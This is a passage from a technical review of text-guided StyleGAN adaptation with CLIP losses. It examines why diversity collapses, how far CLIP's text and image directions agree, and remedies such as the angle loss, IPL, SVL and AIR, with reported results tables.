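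D( G_a(w + M(w)), t ) + λ ‖M(w)‖

The first term is the global CLIP loss, and the second keeps the steps short. Gal and colleagues set λ to 0.5. The mapper sometimes opened the animals' mouths and enlarged their tongues. These flaws tended to appear when the embeddings grew longer (before scaling to length 1), so Gal and colleagues added a penalty on that growth. Adaptation to a new animal took about six hours, including the mapper.

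The collapse argument partly applies to the mapper because, unlike layer selection, the mapper is a network that training with the global loss can change. Without the second term, the mapper would minimize the loss by moving every code to the one that gives the best-scoring cat. The second term opposes this because codes far from that one would need long steps to reach it.

Measurements on faces suggest that mappers usually don't bring all the codes together. Patashnik and colleagues trained mappers for eight prompts, such as "Mohawk" and "Surprised", and found that the average cosine similarity between the steps for different faces was between 0.73 and 0.84 for each prompt. If a mapper moves all the codes in nearly the same direction and by similar amounts, they stay about as far apart. But changing a hairstyle is a much smaller edit than turning the remaining dogs into cats, so the cat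 mapper may behave differently.

Gal and colleagues suggested that the mapper might have reduced diversity in one of their experiments, but they did not measure it. They used the adapted generator and its mapper to make 25,000 cat images, then trained the original dog generator and its discriminator on these images, hoping to give other adaptation methods a better starting point. For all four methods they tried, this worked less well than starting from the adapted generator without the mapper and briefly training the discriminator first.

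### What the pictures show

The most direct comparison of the two losses comes from two plots of CLIP's embedding space. The plot for the global loss shows it leading to adversarial solutions and then to collapse, and Gal and colleagues made a matching plot for the directional loss. They reduced the embeddings to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most.

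Under the directional loss, the dog embeddings shifted in the dog-to-cat direction and remained more spread out. Both plots fit the arguments, but they cover only one pair of animals, and embeddings that overlap in two dimensions may differ in the other 510. Gal and colleagues judged the spread by eye and gave no number for it. The plots also can't show whether the pictures look different to a person, because they show only embeddings.

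They also compared sample images from the source generator, one generator trained with the global loss, and four trained with the directional loss. Of these four, one trained all layers, one trained hand-picked layers, one used adaptive layer-freezing, and one added a mapper. The global loss failed to produce meaningful images for any of the changes they tried. Adaptive layer-freezing gave the best-looking results, and a mapper improved some of them further.

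The global loss fails so completely in these examples that a numerical measure would add little. The benefit of choosing layers adaptively is harder to judge from pictures, because all the versions with the directional loss produced recognisable results, and Gal and colleagues chose which images to show.

Other pictures give indirect evidence of variety. When Gal and colleagues adapted a face generator to new styles, individual people remained recognisable, and many kept their hats or glasses. Methods for editing the source generator's images, such as those that change a person's age or pose, also worked on the adapted one. A collapsed generator would fail both tests, because different codes would no longer give different people. These examples mostly involve faces and changes of style, where training is short, so they are weaker evidence about long runs that change an animal's shape.

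### What the numbers show

The main numerical test compared *StyleGAN-NADA* with methods that learn from example images. All of them started from the same dog generator and adapted it to cats. Gal and colleagues used only text, while each competitor trained on 5, 10 or 100 photographs of cats. There were four competitors:

- **TGAN** continues ordinary GAN training on the new photographs.
- **TGAN + ADA** does the same but also alters the photographs at random, to make a small set go further.
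- **MineGAN** learns which latent codes suit the new photographs and steers the generator towards them.
- **Ojha and colleagues' method**, from *Few-shot Image Generation via Cross-domain Correspondence*, tries to keep the similarities between generated images the same as in the source generator.

To measure quality, Gal and colleagues showed people pairs of images, one from their own method and one from a competitor, and asked which was the better cat. They collected 1,200 responses from 218 people. *StyleGAN-NADA* beat most of the methods trained on 5 or 10 photographs, but Gal and colleagues did not claim the same for those trained on 100. If the responses were spread evenly over all twelve combinations of method and training set, each comparison had about 100 votes. A result near 50% would then have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so small differences in preference are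 weak evidence that one method is better.

Gal and colleagues measured diversity with their version of intra-LPIPS, which needs no training examples. *StyleGAN-NADA* produced more diverse images than even methods trained on 100 photographs. When trained on 5 photographs, MineGAN memorised them. Gal and colleagues plotted the scores in a graph but gave no table of values.

LPIPS rises when a method makes a wider variety of good cats, but it also rises if some images contain strange artefacts or still look partly like dogs, which was a known problem with this adaptation. The quality ratings make it less likely that such images explain the whole result, but people judged single images, so the ratings don't measure how many different cats each method could make.

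The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the directional loss, because each competitor differs from *StyleGAN-NADA* in its training data and the parts of the generator it changes, as well as in its loss. Gal and colleagues gave no diversity score for a generator trained with the global loss, so their claim that the directional loss preserves more variety rests on their argument, plots and sample images.

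Gal and colleagues also tested *StyleGAN-NADA* as preparation for the same four methods. They first adapted the source generator using text, then continued training on real images with each method. For the first 50 steps, they trained only the discriminator, so that it could catch up with the changed generator. The table gives the FID without and with this preparation (lower is better). For cats they started from the dog generator, and for sketches from a face generator.

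| Method | 10 cats | 100 cats | 10 sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ojha and colleagues | 45.1 → 41.2 | 27.5 → 16.2 | 72.7 → 69.9 |
| MineGAN | 79.3 → 51.8 | 27.3 → 21.3 | 62.3 → 60.6 |
| TGAN | 87.1 → 54.5 | 19.1 → 19.4 | 69.4 → 56.5 |
| TGAN + ADA | 52.7 → 49.8 | 19.1 → 25.5 | 56.8 → 57.2 |

The preparation lowered the FID in nine of twelve cases, and by more than 30% in three of them. It helped most consistently when the methods had only 10 cat photographs to learn from and a large change in shape to make. These results are good evidence that text alone moved the generator towards real cats, since an adversarial solution would be a poor starting point. They are weaker evidence about variety, because FID combines quality with diversity and each method then trained on real images before the measurement.

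*CLIP-Guided StyleGAN Inversion for Text-Driven Real Image Editing* (2023) later compared the two losses numerically, using a network trained to edit photographs of faces to match a text description. Replacing the directional loss with the global loss made the edits look artificial and score much worse on measures of whether the requested attributes had changed. This supports the view that the directional loss is better at making edits match the text, but these measures assess how accurately individual photographs were edited, not the variety of a generator's output.

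## Why does diversity still fall under the directional loss?

Long training runs with the directional CLIP loss can still produce nearly identical images, because the loss penalizes collapse less as the adapted images move further from their source images. Between 2021 and 2023, several groups reported this decline in variety. Some attributed it to the way the loss compares offsets, and others to the use of one direction for every image or a single target text.

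### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose, with invented numbers, that CLIP's space had only two dimensions. The source generator makes two dog images, with embeddings (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1), and the text offset from "Dog" to "Cat" points along the first axis. The images differ only along the second axis, so their only diversity is the distance of 0.2 between them.

The adapted generator could move both dogs by 0.2 along the first axis, which gives cats at (0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, −0.1). Both image offsets are then parallel to the text offset, so the loss is zero, and the cats are as far apart as the dogs were. Suppose instead that it turns both dogs into the same cat at (0.2, 0). The first dog's offset is (0.2, −0.1), and its loss is

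1 − 0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.106

The second dog has the same loss by symmetry. If the repeated cat lies further away, at (1, 0), the loss for each dog is only

1 − 1 / √(1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.005

Both collapses eliminate variety, but the penalty for the second is about a twentieth as large, because the same sideways movement makes a smaller angle when the offset is longer. When the offset is already long, doubling it cuts the penalty to about a quarter.

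The directional loss is even smaller when only part of the variety disappears. If the two cats are at (0.2, 0.05) and (0.2, −0.05), half the variety has gone and the loss is 0.030. If only a tenth has gone, the loss is 0.001. The directional loss therefore penalizes the decline in variety only slightly until much of the variety has disappeared.

The varied cats still have the lowest loss of all, so something else must reduce diversity during training. One possible cause is that real images can't move exactly along the text offset. Suppose every image also shifts by an unwanted 0.2 in a third dimension, however it changes. Varied cats that move 0.2 along the text offset then have a loss of 0.29, while a single repeated cat that moves 1 has a loss of 0.02. If the easiest way to move further is to give every animal the same exaggerated features, training will favour those features.

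Unlike the points in this example, CLIP's embeddings lie on a sphere. A real image's embedding can't move arbitrarily far in a straight line, so the real penalty won't fade as completely as it does here.

### Collapse after several hundred steps

In *HyperDomainNet*, Alanov and colleagues found that the directional loss preserved diversity only early in training, which mattered because some target texts need many more steps than others. They stopped the original StyleGAN-NADA after 200 steps because longer runs began to collapse.

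They blamed the drop in diversity on how the directional loss uses cosines. CLIP learned to compare embeddings, which lie on a sphere, but offsets between embeddings don't lie on that sphere. The cosine between two offsets is well defined, but CLIP's training gave it no particular meaning. This is a reason to distrust the directional loss, though it doesn't by itself explain why images should become alike.

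Their remedy, the in-domain angle loss, compares embeddings directly:

L_angle = Σ_(i,j) [ f(G_s(w_i)) · f(G_s(w_j)) − f(G_a(w_i)) · f(G_a(w_j)) ]²

Here f is CLIP's image encoder, G_s and G_a are the source and adapted generators, and the sum runs over pairs of latent codes in a training batch. Each product is the cosine similarity of two images. If two dogs have a similarity of 0.8, the two cats made from the same codes should too. If the cats became identical, their similarity would be 1 and the pair would add 0.2² = 0.04 to the loss, no matter how far the cats had moved from the dogs.

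The two losses are compatible in principle, because the reflection that solves the directional loss exactly also leaves all the similarities unchanged.

Alanov and colleagues tested the new loss on ten target texts, including "Sketch", "Werewolf" and "Zombie". They measured the average CLIP score between the generated images and the target text, using a CLIP model that had not guided the training. They measured diversity as the average cosine distance between the CLIP embeddings of 1,000 generated images.

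| Method | CLIP score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-NADA | 0.270 | 0.196 |
| StyleGAN-NADA with angle loss | 0.249 | 0.394 |
| Domain vector | 0.256 | 0.306 |
| Domain vector with angle loss | 0.240 | 0.398 |

The angle loss doubled StyleGAN-NADA's diversity but somewhat weakened the match with the text, although the CLIP score for "Zombie" rose slightly. The diversity gain is less impressive than it looks, because the diversity measure is close to the quantity that the loss preserves, but the sample images also looked more varied.

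The domain vector in the table, another of their proposals, replaces the training of 24 million weights with the training of about 6,000 numbers, each of which scales one channel inside the generator. This raised diversity from 0.196 to 0.306 without changing the loss, even though training ran for 600 steps instead of 200. Diversity therefore seems to depend heavily on how freely the generator can change. The restriction is unsuitable when the target is very different from the source, because more of the weights then need to change.

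HyperDomainNet predicts the domain vector from the embedding of a target text, so one network can serve many texts. When Alanov and colleagues trained it on 20 texts with only the directional loss, it collapsed within each style. Its average diversity over ten texts was 0.099, with a CLIP score of 0.275. They then added a penalty that kept every scaling number close to 1, the value that leaves the generator unchanged. Diversity rose to 0.306, but the CLIP score fell to 0.218 and the styles of different texts began to mix. Also adding a directional loss between pairs of target texts separated the styles again, with a diversity of 0.250 and a CLIP score of 0.247.

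### When the target is a single picture

The same loss of variety appears in one-shot adaptation, where the target is one reference image instead of a text. Abdollahzadeh and colleagues count this as the smallest case of few-shot generation, which uses 1 to 50 training images, while adaptation from text alone is zero-shot. StyleGAN-NADA's code handles the one-shot case by replacing the text offset with

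f(reference) − average of f(source images)

A reference image shows more than a style. If it is a drawing of a young woman with long hair, the direction from the average face to the drawing includes her sex, age and hair as well as the pencil lines. Every adapted image then moves towards the same woman.

Zhu, Abdal and colleagues (2021) proposed a better starting point in *Mind the Gap* (not the paper by Liang and colleagues on CLIP's embeddings, which has the same main title). They replaced the average with a counterpart of the reference, a similar face that the source generator can produce. Subtracting the counterpart's embedding from the reference's removes much of the person's identity and leaves the style.

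To find the counterpart, Zhu and colleagues searched for a latent code whose image resembles the reference drawing. If the search moves too far from the codes the generator normally uses, it reproduces the drawing itself, leaving no style difference to measure. They therefore penalized this distance ten times as strongly as the original search method did.

They also added a loss to preserve the differences between images:

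L_within = 1 − cos( f(G_s(w)) − f(counterpart), f(G_a(w)) − f(reference) )

Under L_within, each adapted image should differ from the reference in the same direction as its source image differs from the counterpart. This loss also ignores the length of these differences. If every adapted image moved nine tenths of the way towards the reference along a straight line, the directions and L_within would stay the same, but the angle loss would increase because the images would be more similar to one another.

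In a user study with 187 responses, 73% preferred the new method to StyleGAN-NADA for quality, and 80% thought its images stayed closer to the source. The competing methods did better on similarity to the reference, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as a sign of overfitting and mode collapse. The new method sometimes failed when the reference showed an extreme pose.

Alanov and colleagues added their angle loss to this method and adapted a face generator to a single sketch. They then compared the results with a set of about 300 face sketches:

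| Method | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-NADA | 124.55 | 0.118 | 0 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 78.35 | 0.326 | 0.017 |
| Zhu and colleagues, with angle loss | 71.46 | 0.503 | 0.014 |
| Domain vector, with angle loss | 72.71 | 0.472 | 0.028 |

The angle loss improved the FID, but recall, the measure of variety, did not improve. In a set of 300 sketches, a recall of 0.017 corresponds to about five sketches and 0.014 to about four, so the difference is negligible. The better FID came with higher precision, which suggests more realistic sketches rather than a wider range of them. Low recall is partly unavoidable here, since one sketch gives little information about how the others look.

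In *Towards Diverse and Faithful One-shot Adaption of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022) returned to the average source embedding because a counterpart can share features of the target style, such as red lips, which the subtraction then also removes. Their method, DiFa, preserves variety in the latent codes instead. During training, it estimates the codes of source and adapted images, finds the 50% to 70% of numbers in them that change least on average, and penalises any change in those numbers. Zhang and colleagues assume that these numbers control attributes the adaptation should not change, such as sex and hair length.

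In a user study, participants chose DiFa over StyleGAN-NADA 79% of the time for consistency with the source image, and over the method from Zhu and colleagues 64% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also found that a collapsed generator can get a better FID. The few-shot method of Ojha and colleagues, trained on one Modigliani portrait, produced near-copies of it but had a better FID than DiFa, 171.6 against 187.3. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the test set, where eight of the ten portraits show women, so a generator that repeats one woman matches the set better than one that makes men and women equally often.

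### A separate direction for each image

Adapted images of different people may still share the same odd details. In *Zero-shot Generative Model Adaptation via Image-specific Prompt Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023) documented several cases in StyleGAN-NADA. Faces adapted to "Ukiyo-e", a style of Japanese woodblock print, had blue eyebrows, those adapted to "Wall painting" had red cheeks, and those adapted to "Anime painting" squinted.

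Guo and colleagues blamed the fixed text offset. Every pair of images has the same target direction, so every pair gives the generator the same training signal and features specific to one person tend to disappear. Their method, image-specific prompt learning or IPL, computes a separate text offset for each image in two stages:

1. **Learning the prompts.** A small network turns each latent code into four vectors that take the place of words in a prompt. Followed by the source label, such as "Human", they form the source prompt for that image. Followed by the target label, such as "Tolkien elf", they form its target prompt.
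2. **Training the generator.** The adapted generator trains with the directional loss, but the text offset for image i is now ΔT_i = g(target prompt i) − g(source prompt i), where g is CLIP's text encoder.

In the first stage, the network minimises

Σ_(i≠j) s_ij − Σ_i s_ii − λ Σ_i cos( g(target prompt i), g(target label) )

where s_ij is the CLIP score of source image i with source prompt j. The first two terms make each prompt fit its own image better than the others. The last term keeps the prompts compatible with the target. A prompt for a human face might encode round ears, for example, which would be wrong for an elf.

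The same four vectors appear in both prompts for an image. If the text encoder just added the vectors' meaning to the label's, the vectors' contribution would cancel in the subtraction and every image would have the same offset again. The method therefore relies on the vectors and the label interacting inside the encoder.

Each stage takes 300 steps, and the whole procedure takes 10 to 20 minutes. Guo and colleagues compared it with StyleGAN-NADA on ten adaptations, the first seven from faces and the last three from dogs. They used the Inception Score (higher is better) and also asked 121 people which images they preferred:

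| Target | StyleGAN-NADA | IPL | Prefer IPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disney | 2.721 | 3.089 | 82.6% |
| Anime painting | 2.450 | 3.051 | 79.3% |
| Wall painting | 2.183 | 2.676 | 80.9% |
| Ukiyo-e | 2.205 | 2.974 | 85.9% |
| Pixar character | 2.703 | 2.785 | 86.7% |
| Tolkien elf | 2.479 | 2.778 | 76.8% |
| Werewolf | 2.619 | 2.809 | 72.7% |
| Cartoon | 6.505 | 8.658 | 87.6% |
| Pointillism | 5.419 | 6.913 | 78.5% |
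| Cubism | 4.165 | 6.450 | 74.3% |

IPL had the higher Inception Score in every comparison, and participants in the user study chose it 80.5% of the time on average. Neither result measures variety very directly. The Inception Score measures variety across a classifier's object categories, so it suits a set of faces poorly. Guo and colleagues also used the score to choose λ for each target, which gives IPL an advantage on that measure. Participants judged how well the images matched the target label and preserved the source image, not how much the images differed from one another.

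Similarity scores from a face-recognition network are more relevant evidence, because a collapsed generator would make different people look the same. The adapted faces resembled their source faces more closely under IPL for six of the seven face targets. The exception was "Ukiyo-e", where the similarity fell from 0.775 to 0.632 although the Inception Score rose. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to the style, in which faces tend to have narrow eyes and pale skin.

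λ controls the trade-off between variety and the target style. The adapted images hardly differed from the source images when λ was zero, while at 20 the prompts became more alike and some of the shared flaws returned.

The most informative experiment tested whether badly chosen words caused the collapse. Guo and colleagues replaced the hand-written prompt with a learned one, but used the same learned prompt for every image. The blue eyebrows and the Pixar characters' gloomy expressions remained. They also tried prompts from an untrained network, which differed from image to image but had no learned relation to the images. These produced realistic photographs without the target style. Varying the prompts at random is therefore not enough, at least if the images are also supposed to take on the target style. All of these comparisons rest on sample pictures.

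More detailed prompts reduced one flaw but introduced another. Adding "with black eyebrows" to the "Ukiyo-e" prompt removed the blue but joined the eyebrows. Adding "with eyes looking forward" to "Anime painting" reduced the squinting, but many faces then seemed to have bleeding eyes.

### Several versions of the target text

In *Improving Diversity in Zero-Shot GAN Adaptation with Semantic Variations*, Jeon, Liu and colleagues (2023) focused on the target instead. The word "Cat" covers both a smiling Sphynx and a brown Scottish Fold, but CLIP's text encoder maps it to a single embedding. The team therefore created six variations of that embedding, a technique later papers call SVL.

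Each variation adds a learned vector z_k to the embedding of the target text t:

v_k = g(t) + ε z_k / ‖z_k‖

ε equals the length of g(t), so the added vector is as long as the original embedding. One loss keeps every variation close to the target text, and another pushes the added vectors towards right angles with each other, so they don't all encode the same change.

The geometry limits how well both aims can be met. If the six added vectors are at right angles to one another, the variations' cosine similarity with the original text can average at most about 0.84. At that maximum, their similarity with one another is about 0.65, not far above the average of 0.51 that Liang and colleagues measured between pairs of text embeddings. The variations therefore differ considerably, and nothing but their closeness to "Cat" ensures that each describes a possible cat.

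The second stage trains the generator on all seven text offsets, one from the original text and six from its variations. Instead of assigning a text to each image, the directional moment loss compares the two sets of offsets as a whole:

L_moment = 1 − cos( mean ΔI, mean ΔT ) + λ_cov ‖ C_I − C_T ‖

The matrices C_I and C_T describe how the image offsets and text offsets, respectively, spread across directions. Jeon and colleagues call them covariances, although the formula doesn't subtract the mean. The second term is meant to keep the image offsets from all pointing the same way.

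However, offsets can vary even when the generated images don't. In the two-dimensional example, the repeated cat had a different offset from each dog, while the varied cats had identical offsets. So the second term doesn't rule out collapse in general, but it can encourage kinds of variety that the source images lacked.

Two further losses preserve what the source generator had learned. Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, penalises changes to the weights in proportion to their importance for the original images. A relation loss keeps the pattern of similarities between images much as it was, like the angle loss from Alanov and colleagues. For the change from dogs to cats, Jeon and colleagues measured intra-LPIPS (higher is more varied) with different combinations:

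| Method | Intra-LPIPS |
|---|---|
| Directional loss, without layer-freezing | 0.402 |
| StyleGAN-NADA, with layer-freezing | 0.460 |
| Directional loss with EWC | 0.480 |
| Moment loss | 0.464 |
| Moment loss with EWC | 0.493 |
| Moment loss with EWC and relation loss | 0.507 |

The full method clearly beat StyleGAN-NADA, but the moment loss alone only matched it. The relation loss added 0.014, which is about as large as the reported spread. The few-shot method of Ojha and colleagues reached an intra-LPIPS of 0.575 with ten cat photographs, but its images were poor, and artefacts can raise that score.

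The FID improved from 81.8 with two variations to 61.3 with six, then worsened to 66.7 with eight. Jeon and colleagues suggest that using many variations makes the first stage harder to optimise.

They also asked 58 people about the opposite change, from cats to dogs. The participants chose the new method for quality 86.8% of the time, and most also chose it when asked which set of four images was the most diverse.

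To track diversity, Jeon and colleagues measured how far the images' CLIP embeddings lay from their common centre over 2,000 training steps. The spread shrank under both the directional loss and the moment loss, but more slowly under the moment loss. EWC and the relation loss slowed the decline further. Someone still has to decide when to stop training, and the method struggles when the target is very different from the source, such as when turning dogs into the Joker.

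### Comparing the explanations

A shared direction can't be the whole cause of the collapse, because moving every image by the same amount in the same direction leaves the distances between them unchanged. Experiments also support this. With a single fixed text offset, EWC raised intra-LPIPS from 0.402 to 0.480, and the angle loss doubled the diversity of StyleGAN-NADA's images in CLIP's space.

The shared direction better explains the blue eyebrows. A generator can add the same detail to every face while the faces still differ in other ways, and a single text offset does not push it to vary that detail. The experiment with one learned prompt for all images supports this, because better wording did not help while every image shared the same prompt. However, the experiment doesn't distinguish between Guo and colleagues' explanation and Jeon and colleagues' explanation, since one shared prompt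 also means one target.

The moment loss raised diversity from 0.402 to 0.464 without giving any image its own direction, so improving diversity doesn't require matching a text to each image. But the matrices C_I and C_T in the moment loss depend on the length of the offsets, which the plain directional loss ignores. Part of the gain may therefore come from limiting how far the images move rather than from having several targets.

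IPL and the moment loss both still use cosines between offsets, yet the reported images were more varied with both, so these results don't support the idea that such cosines are the main problem. The angle loss differs from the directional loss by comparing embeddings that lie on the sphere and by directly penalising images for becoming more similar. The penalty alone could explain the improvement, so the success of the angle loss doesn't show whether the cosines are the main problem.

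The most consistent pattern is that images stay more varied when the generator changes less. EWC alone improved diversity more than the moment loss alone, and combining them gained less than the sum of their separate effects. Layer-freezing, the domain vector and HyperDomainNet's penalty on large changes also preserved variety. This fits the two-dimensional example, where the penalty on collapse weakens as the images move away from their sources. The evidence is indirect, because these methods restrict the generator's weights, not the length of the image offsets. A more direct test would limit only that length, without changing the text, the loss or which weights are trainable.

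If limiting how much the images change preserves variety, a method can also look diverse because it has not adapted them enough. This may be true of the two newer methods, IPL and SVL. When Liu, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2025) re-tested them on 18 adaptations in *AIR*, both often left out features of the target, and their average intra-LPIPS was only about 1% above StyleGAN-NADA's.

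## Do text directions in CLIP match changes in images?

Text offsets and image offsets in CLIP's space point in only roughly the same direction, and they tend to diverge more when the two concepts are further apart. The directional CLIP loss, including the versions in IPL and SVL, uses text offsets to set the direction in which images should change. If the offset from real dog images to real cat images points in a different direction, a generator can follow the text offset exactly and still produce images that don't match real cats.

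### What contrastive training guarantees

There is a good reason to expect the offsets to match. CLIP keeps images and texts in separate regions, and Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) note that this separation often persists even after large-scale training. But suppose the separation were the same everywhere, so that every image embedding equalled its caption's embedding t plus a constant vector c. Subtracting dog from cat would then cancel c:

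(t_cat + c) − (t_dog + c) = t_cat − t_dog

If the gap between matching image and text embeddings were the same for every concept, the image offset would equal the text offset. The gap can therefore interfere with the directional loss only if it varies from one concept to another.

CLIP's training only rewards matching images with their captions and never compares offsets, so it does nothing directly to prevent this variation. Write v_cat and v_dog for the embeddings of two photographs. The product of the two offsets is

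ΔI · ΔT = ( v_cat · t_cat − v_cat · t_dog ) + ( v_dog · t_dog − v_dog · t_cat )

Each bracket is the margin by which a photograph scores higher with its own caption than with the other caption. If CLIP matches both photographs correctly, both margins are positive, so the angle between the offsets is below 90 degrees. Correct matching therefore guarantees only that the offset misalignment (one minus the cosine of that angle) is below 1, while minimizing the directional loss pushes it toward 0.

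Two unrelated photographs usually can't produce a value of 0, which requires the image and text offsets to be parallel. Liang and colleagues measured average cosines of 0.47 between photographs and 0.51 between texts, which gives offsets about 1.03 and 0.99 long. For offsets of these lengths to be parallel, the two margins would have to add up to about 1.02. But most CLIP scores lie between 0 and 0.4, so the margins can hardly add up to more than 0.8. A dog and a cat generated from the same latent code share a pose and a background, which shortens the image offset and makes closer alignment possible.

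*Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (Herzog, 2026) re-examines the related hypothesis that contrastive training aligns images with texts but neglects how images relate to one another. An image offset is one such relation.

### Measuring the mismatch

In *AIR*, Liu and colleagues (a different team from the one behind *FuseDream*) measured how far the offsets diverge. They posted the first version in June 2025 and later extended the measurements to eight models. For two concepts α and β, such as two ImageNet categories, they define offset misalignment as

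M(α, β) = 1 − cos( f̄(β) − f̄(α), g(β) − g(α) )

where f̄ is the average embedding of all the images of a concept and g is the embedding of a text such as "a photo of a cat". The distance between the concepts depends only on their images:

D(α, β) = 1 − cos( f(β), f(α) )

They drew 5,000 pairs of concepts from each of six datasets: ImageNet, Caltech-101, CIFAR-100, OpenImages, MS COCO and Visual Genome. Pictures in the last three often show several objects, so they cut out each one first. The eight models were three versions of CLIP and two of SigLIP, with different image encoders, plus EVA-CLIP, DFN5B-CLIP and MobileCLIP.

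Misalignment rose with concept distance in all eight models. One example from ImageNet compares two routes to the same breed of dog:

| Change | Concept distance | Offset misalignment | Angle between offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish Terrier to Bernese Mountain Dog | 0.307 | 0.285 | 44° |
| Grey Wolf to Bernese Mountain Dog | 0.426 | 0.576 | 65° |

Both text offsets contain information about the image change, since two random directions in 512 dimensions would be nearly at right angles. But even between two breeds of dog, the text offset is 44 degrees away from the image offset. These figures also use averages over many images, in which differences of pose and background mostly cancel, so the offset between two individual photographs would usually match the text less well.

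Liu and colleagues suggest that image and text directions align better for close concepts because these lie in a smooth part of the space, whereas a larger change crosses regions that curve differently for images and texts. A fixed amount of random error in every embedding would have the opposite effect, because it would tilt short offsets more than long ones.

The margins may explain the correlation more simply. The cosine between the offsets equals the sum of the margins divided by the product of the offsets' lengths. As concepts move apart, the image offset gets longer, but the narrow range of CLIP's scores limits the margins, so the cosine tends to fall. If so, part of the correlation comes from how CLIP scores images and texts in general and has little to do with the particular concepts.

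### Does the mismatch make worse images?

Liu and colleagues tested this by using the directional loss to adapt generators from humans to babies and from dogs to cats. They kept the source text fixed and varied the target text with CLIP's standard templates to produce different amounts of misalignment. FID generally worsened as misalignment increased. This is only moderate evidence, because changing the wording also changes what the text describes. The templates include phrases such as "a drawing of a", and a generator that followed that wording would compare badly with photographs regardless of alignment.

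A second experiment changed the guide and kept the task the same. The table shows StyleGAN-NADA with each of the eight models in place of its usual CLIP, ordered by their average misalignment:

| Guide | Average misalignment | FID, Human to Baby | FID, Dog to Cat | Intra-LPIPS, Dog to Cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFN5B-CLIP | 0.331 | 58.8 | 57.4 | 0.467 |
| SigLIP SoViT-400m | 0.352 | 59.4 | 58.6 | 0.461 |
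| SigLIP ViT-L/16 | 0.387 | 61.7 | 61.4 | 0.458 |
| CLIP ConvNext-L | 0.408 | 63.0 | 62.3 | 0.456 |
| EVA-CLIP 8B | 0.485 | 66.2 | 67.4 | 0.449 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.537 | 68.4 | 70.9 | 0.444 |
| CLIP RN50x64 | 0.613 | 73.0 | 76.6 | 0.439 |
| MobileCLIP | 0.652 | 74.8 | 89.1 | 0.433 |

All three measures follow the order of misalignment exactly. The models also differ in size, design and training data, so better alignment may not be the cause. Size alone probably doesn't explain the order, because EVA-CLIP 8B is by far the largest of the eight models but comes fifth.

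### How AIR corrects the direction

AIR (adaptation with iterative refinement) uses the finding that text directions are more accurate over short distances. Partway through training, the adapted generator already makes images closer to cats than the original dogs were. If the method measures the remaining change from these images, the text offset should be more accurate.

The difficulty is that nobody has a word for an animal halfway between a dog and a cat, so AIR has to learn a description of one:

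1. **Start normally.** For the first half of the run, the generator trains with the ordinary directional loss.
2. **Save an anchor.** At intervals of a tenth of the run, the method keeps a frozen copy of the adapted generator. The images from this copy are the anchor.
3. **Learn its description.** The description consists of four adjustable vectors, initially "A photo of a", followed by a label that blends the source and target words in proportion to the progress so far. Over 200 steps, the method adjusts the vectors so that the offset from the previous anchor's description runs parallel to the offset between the two anchors' images.
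4. **Set a new direction.** The text offset now runs from the learned description to the target text.
5. **Train towards it.** During the second half of the run, the generator trains with the original directional loss plus a second one that starts from the latest anchor.

If G_i is the anchor generator, p_i its learned description and t the target text, the added loss is

L_adaptive = 1 − cos( f(G_a(w)) − f(G_i(w)), g(t) − g(p_i) )

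Step 3 makes a text offset parallel to an image offset, so it relies on the same assumption that Liu and colleagues criticise. They argue that the assumption is more accurate here because consecutive anchors are close together. An ablation supports this, since the FID for Dog to Cat rose from 56.2 to 61.8 when they learned each description directly from the original source instead of the previous anchor. Learning a separate description for every image, as IPL does, raised it to 104.6, much worse than StyleGAN-NADA without any anchors.

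It also matters when the added loss starts. When it was active from the beginning, the FID for Dog to Cat was 83.3, worse than StyleGAN-NADA's 70.9. AIR therefore depends on the ordinary directional loss to get reasonably close to the target first. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that very large changes, such as from humans to cats, remain difficult for this reason.

To check whether the new directions were more accurate, they compared each method's text directions with image offsets computed from real target photographs:

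| Method | Misalignment, Human to Baby | Misalignment, Dog to Cat |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-NADA | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| IPL | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| SVL | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| AIR | 0.49 | 0.26 |

For Dog to Cat, AIR reduced the angle between the text direction and the real change in images from about 63 degrees to 42. This comparison favors AIR because it measures only AIR's last direction, from the final anchor to the target, while the other methods' directions start from the original source. IPL and SVL, which use several text directions to increase variety, were further from the real change than StyleGAN-NADA's single direction. For babies, SVL's directions were almost at right angles to the real change.

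Anchors could also help preserve diversity. In the two-dimensional example of the dogs and cats, two dogs that became the same distant cat had a directional loss of only 0.005 each, because their sideways movement was small compared with the whole offset. If the method measured from anchors at (0.8, 0.1) and (0.8, −0.1) instead, collapse onto the same cat at (1, 0) would add a loss of 0.106. However, the new loss would not separate images that had already become alike before the method saved the anchors.

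### Testing the earlier remedies again

Liu and colleagues also ran the competing methods on 18 adaptations of StyleGAN, guided by the same CLIP model. Besides StyleGAN-NADA, IPL and SVL, they included HyperGAN-CLIP, a 2024 method that trains an extra network to adjust StyleGAN's layers. There were enough real photographs to compute an FID only for babies and cats, and they used 5,000 generated images for it. The last two columns give each method's share of the votes in a user study with 220 responses.

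| Method | FID, Human to Baby | FID, Dog to Cat | Average intra-LPIPS | Best quality | Most diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-NADA | 68.35 | 70.87 | 0.4519 | 24.8% | 22.4% |
| IPL | 68.48 | 83.29 | 0.4575 | 4.2% | 32.8% |
| SVL | 158.76 | 65.79 | 0.4552 | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| HyperGAN-CLIP | 123.55 | 88.71 | 0.4359 | 11.7% | 3.4% |
| AIR | 62.13 | 56.20 | 0.4588 | 55.7% | 30.6% |

AIR made the best images, with the lowest FID on both tasks and more than half the votes for quality. Liu and colleagues also used DINOv2, an image network with no text encoder, to compare generated images with collected examples for eight targets. AIR's images were closer to the examples than StyleGAN-NADA's on all eight.

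The differences in diversity are much smaller. AIR's average intra-LPIPS is 1.5% above StyleGAN-NADA's and 0.3% above IPL's. The gain over StyleGAN-NADA is consistent, with AIR scoring higher on 17 of the 18 adaptations, but IPL beat AIR on seven. IPL also received slightly more votes for diversity, although a gap of two percentage points means little with 220 responses.

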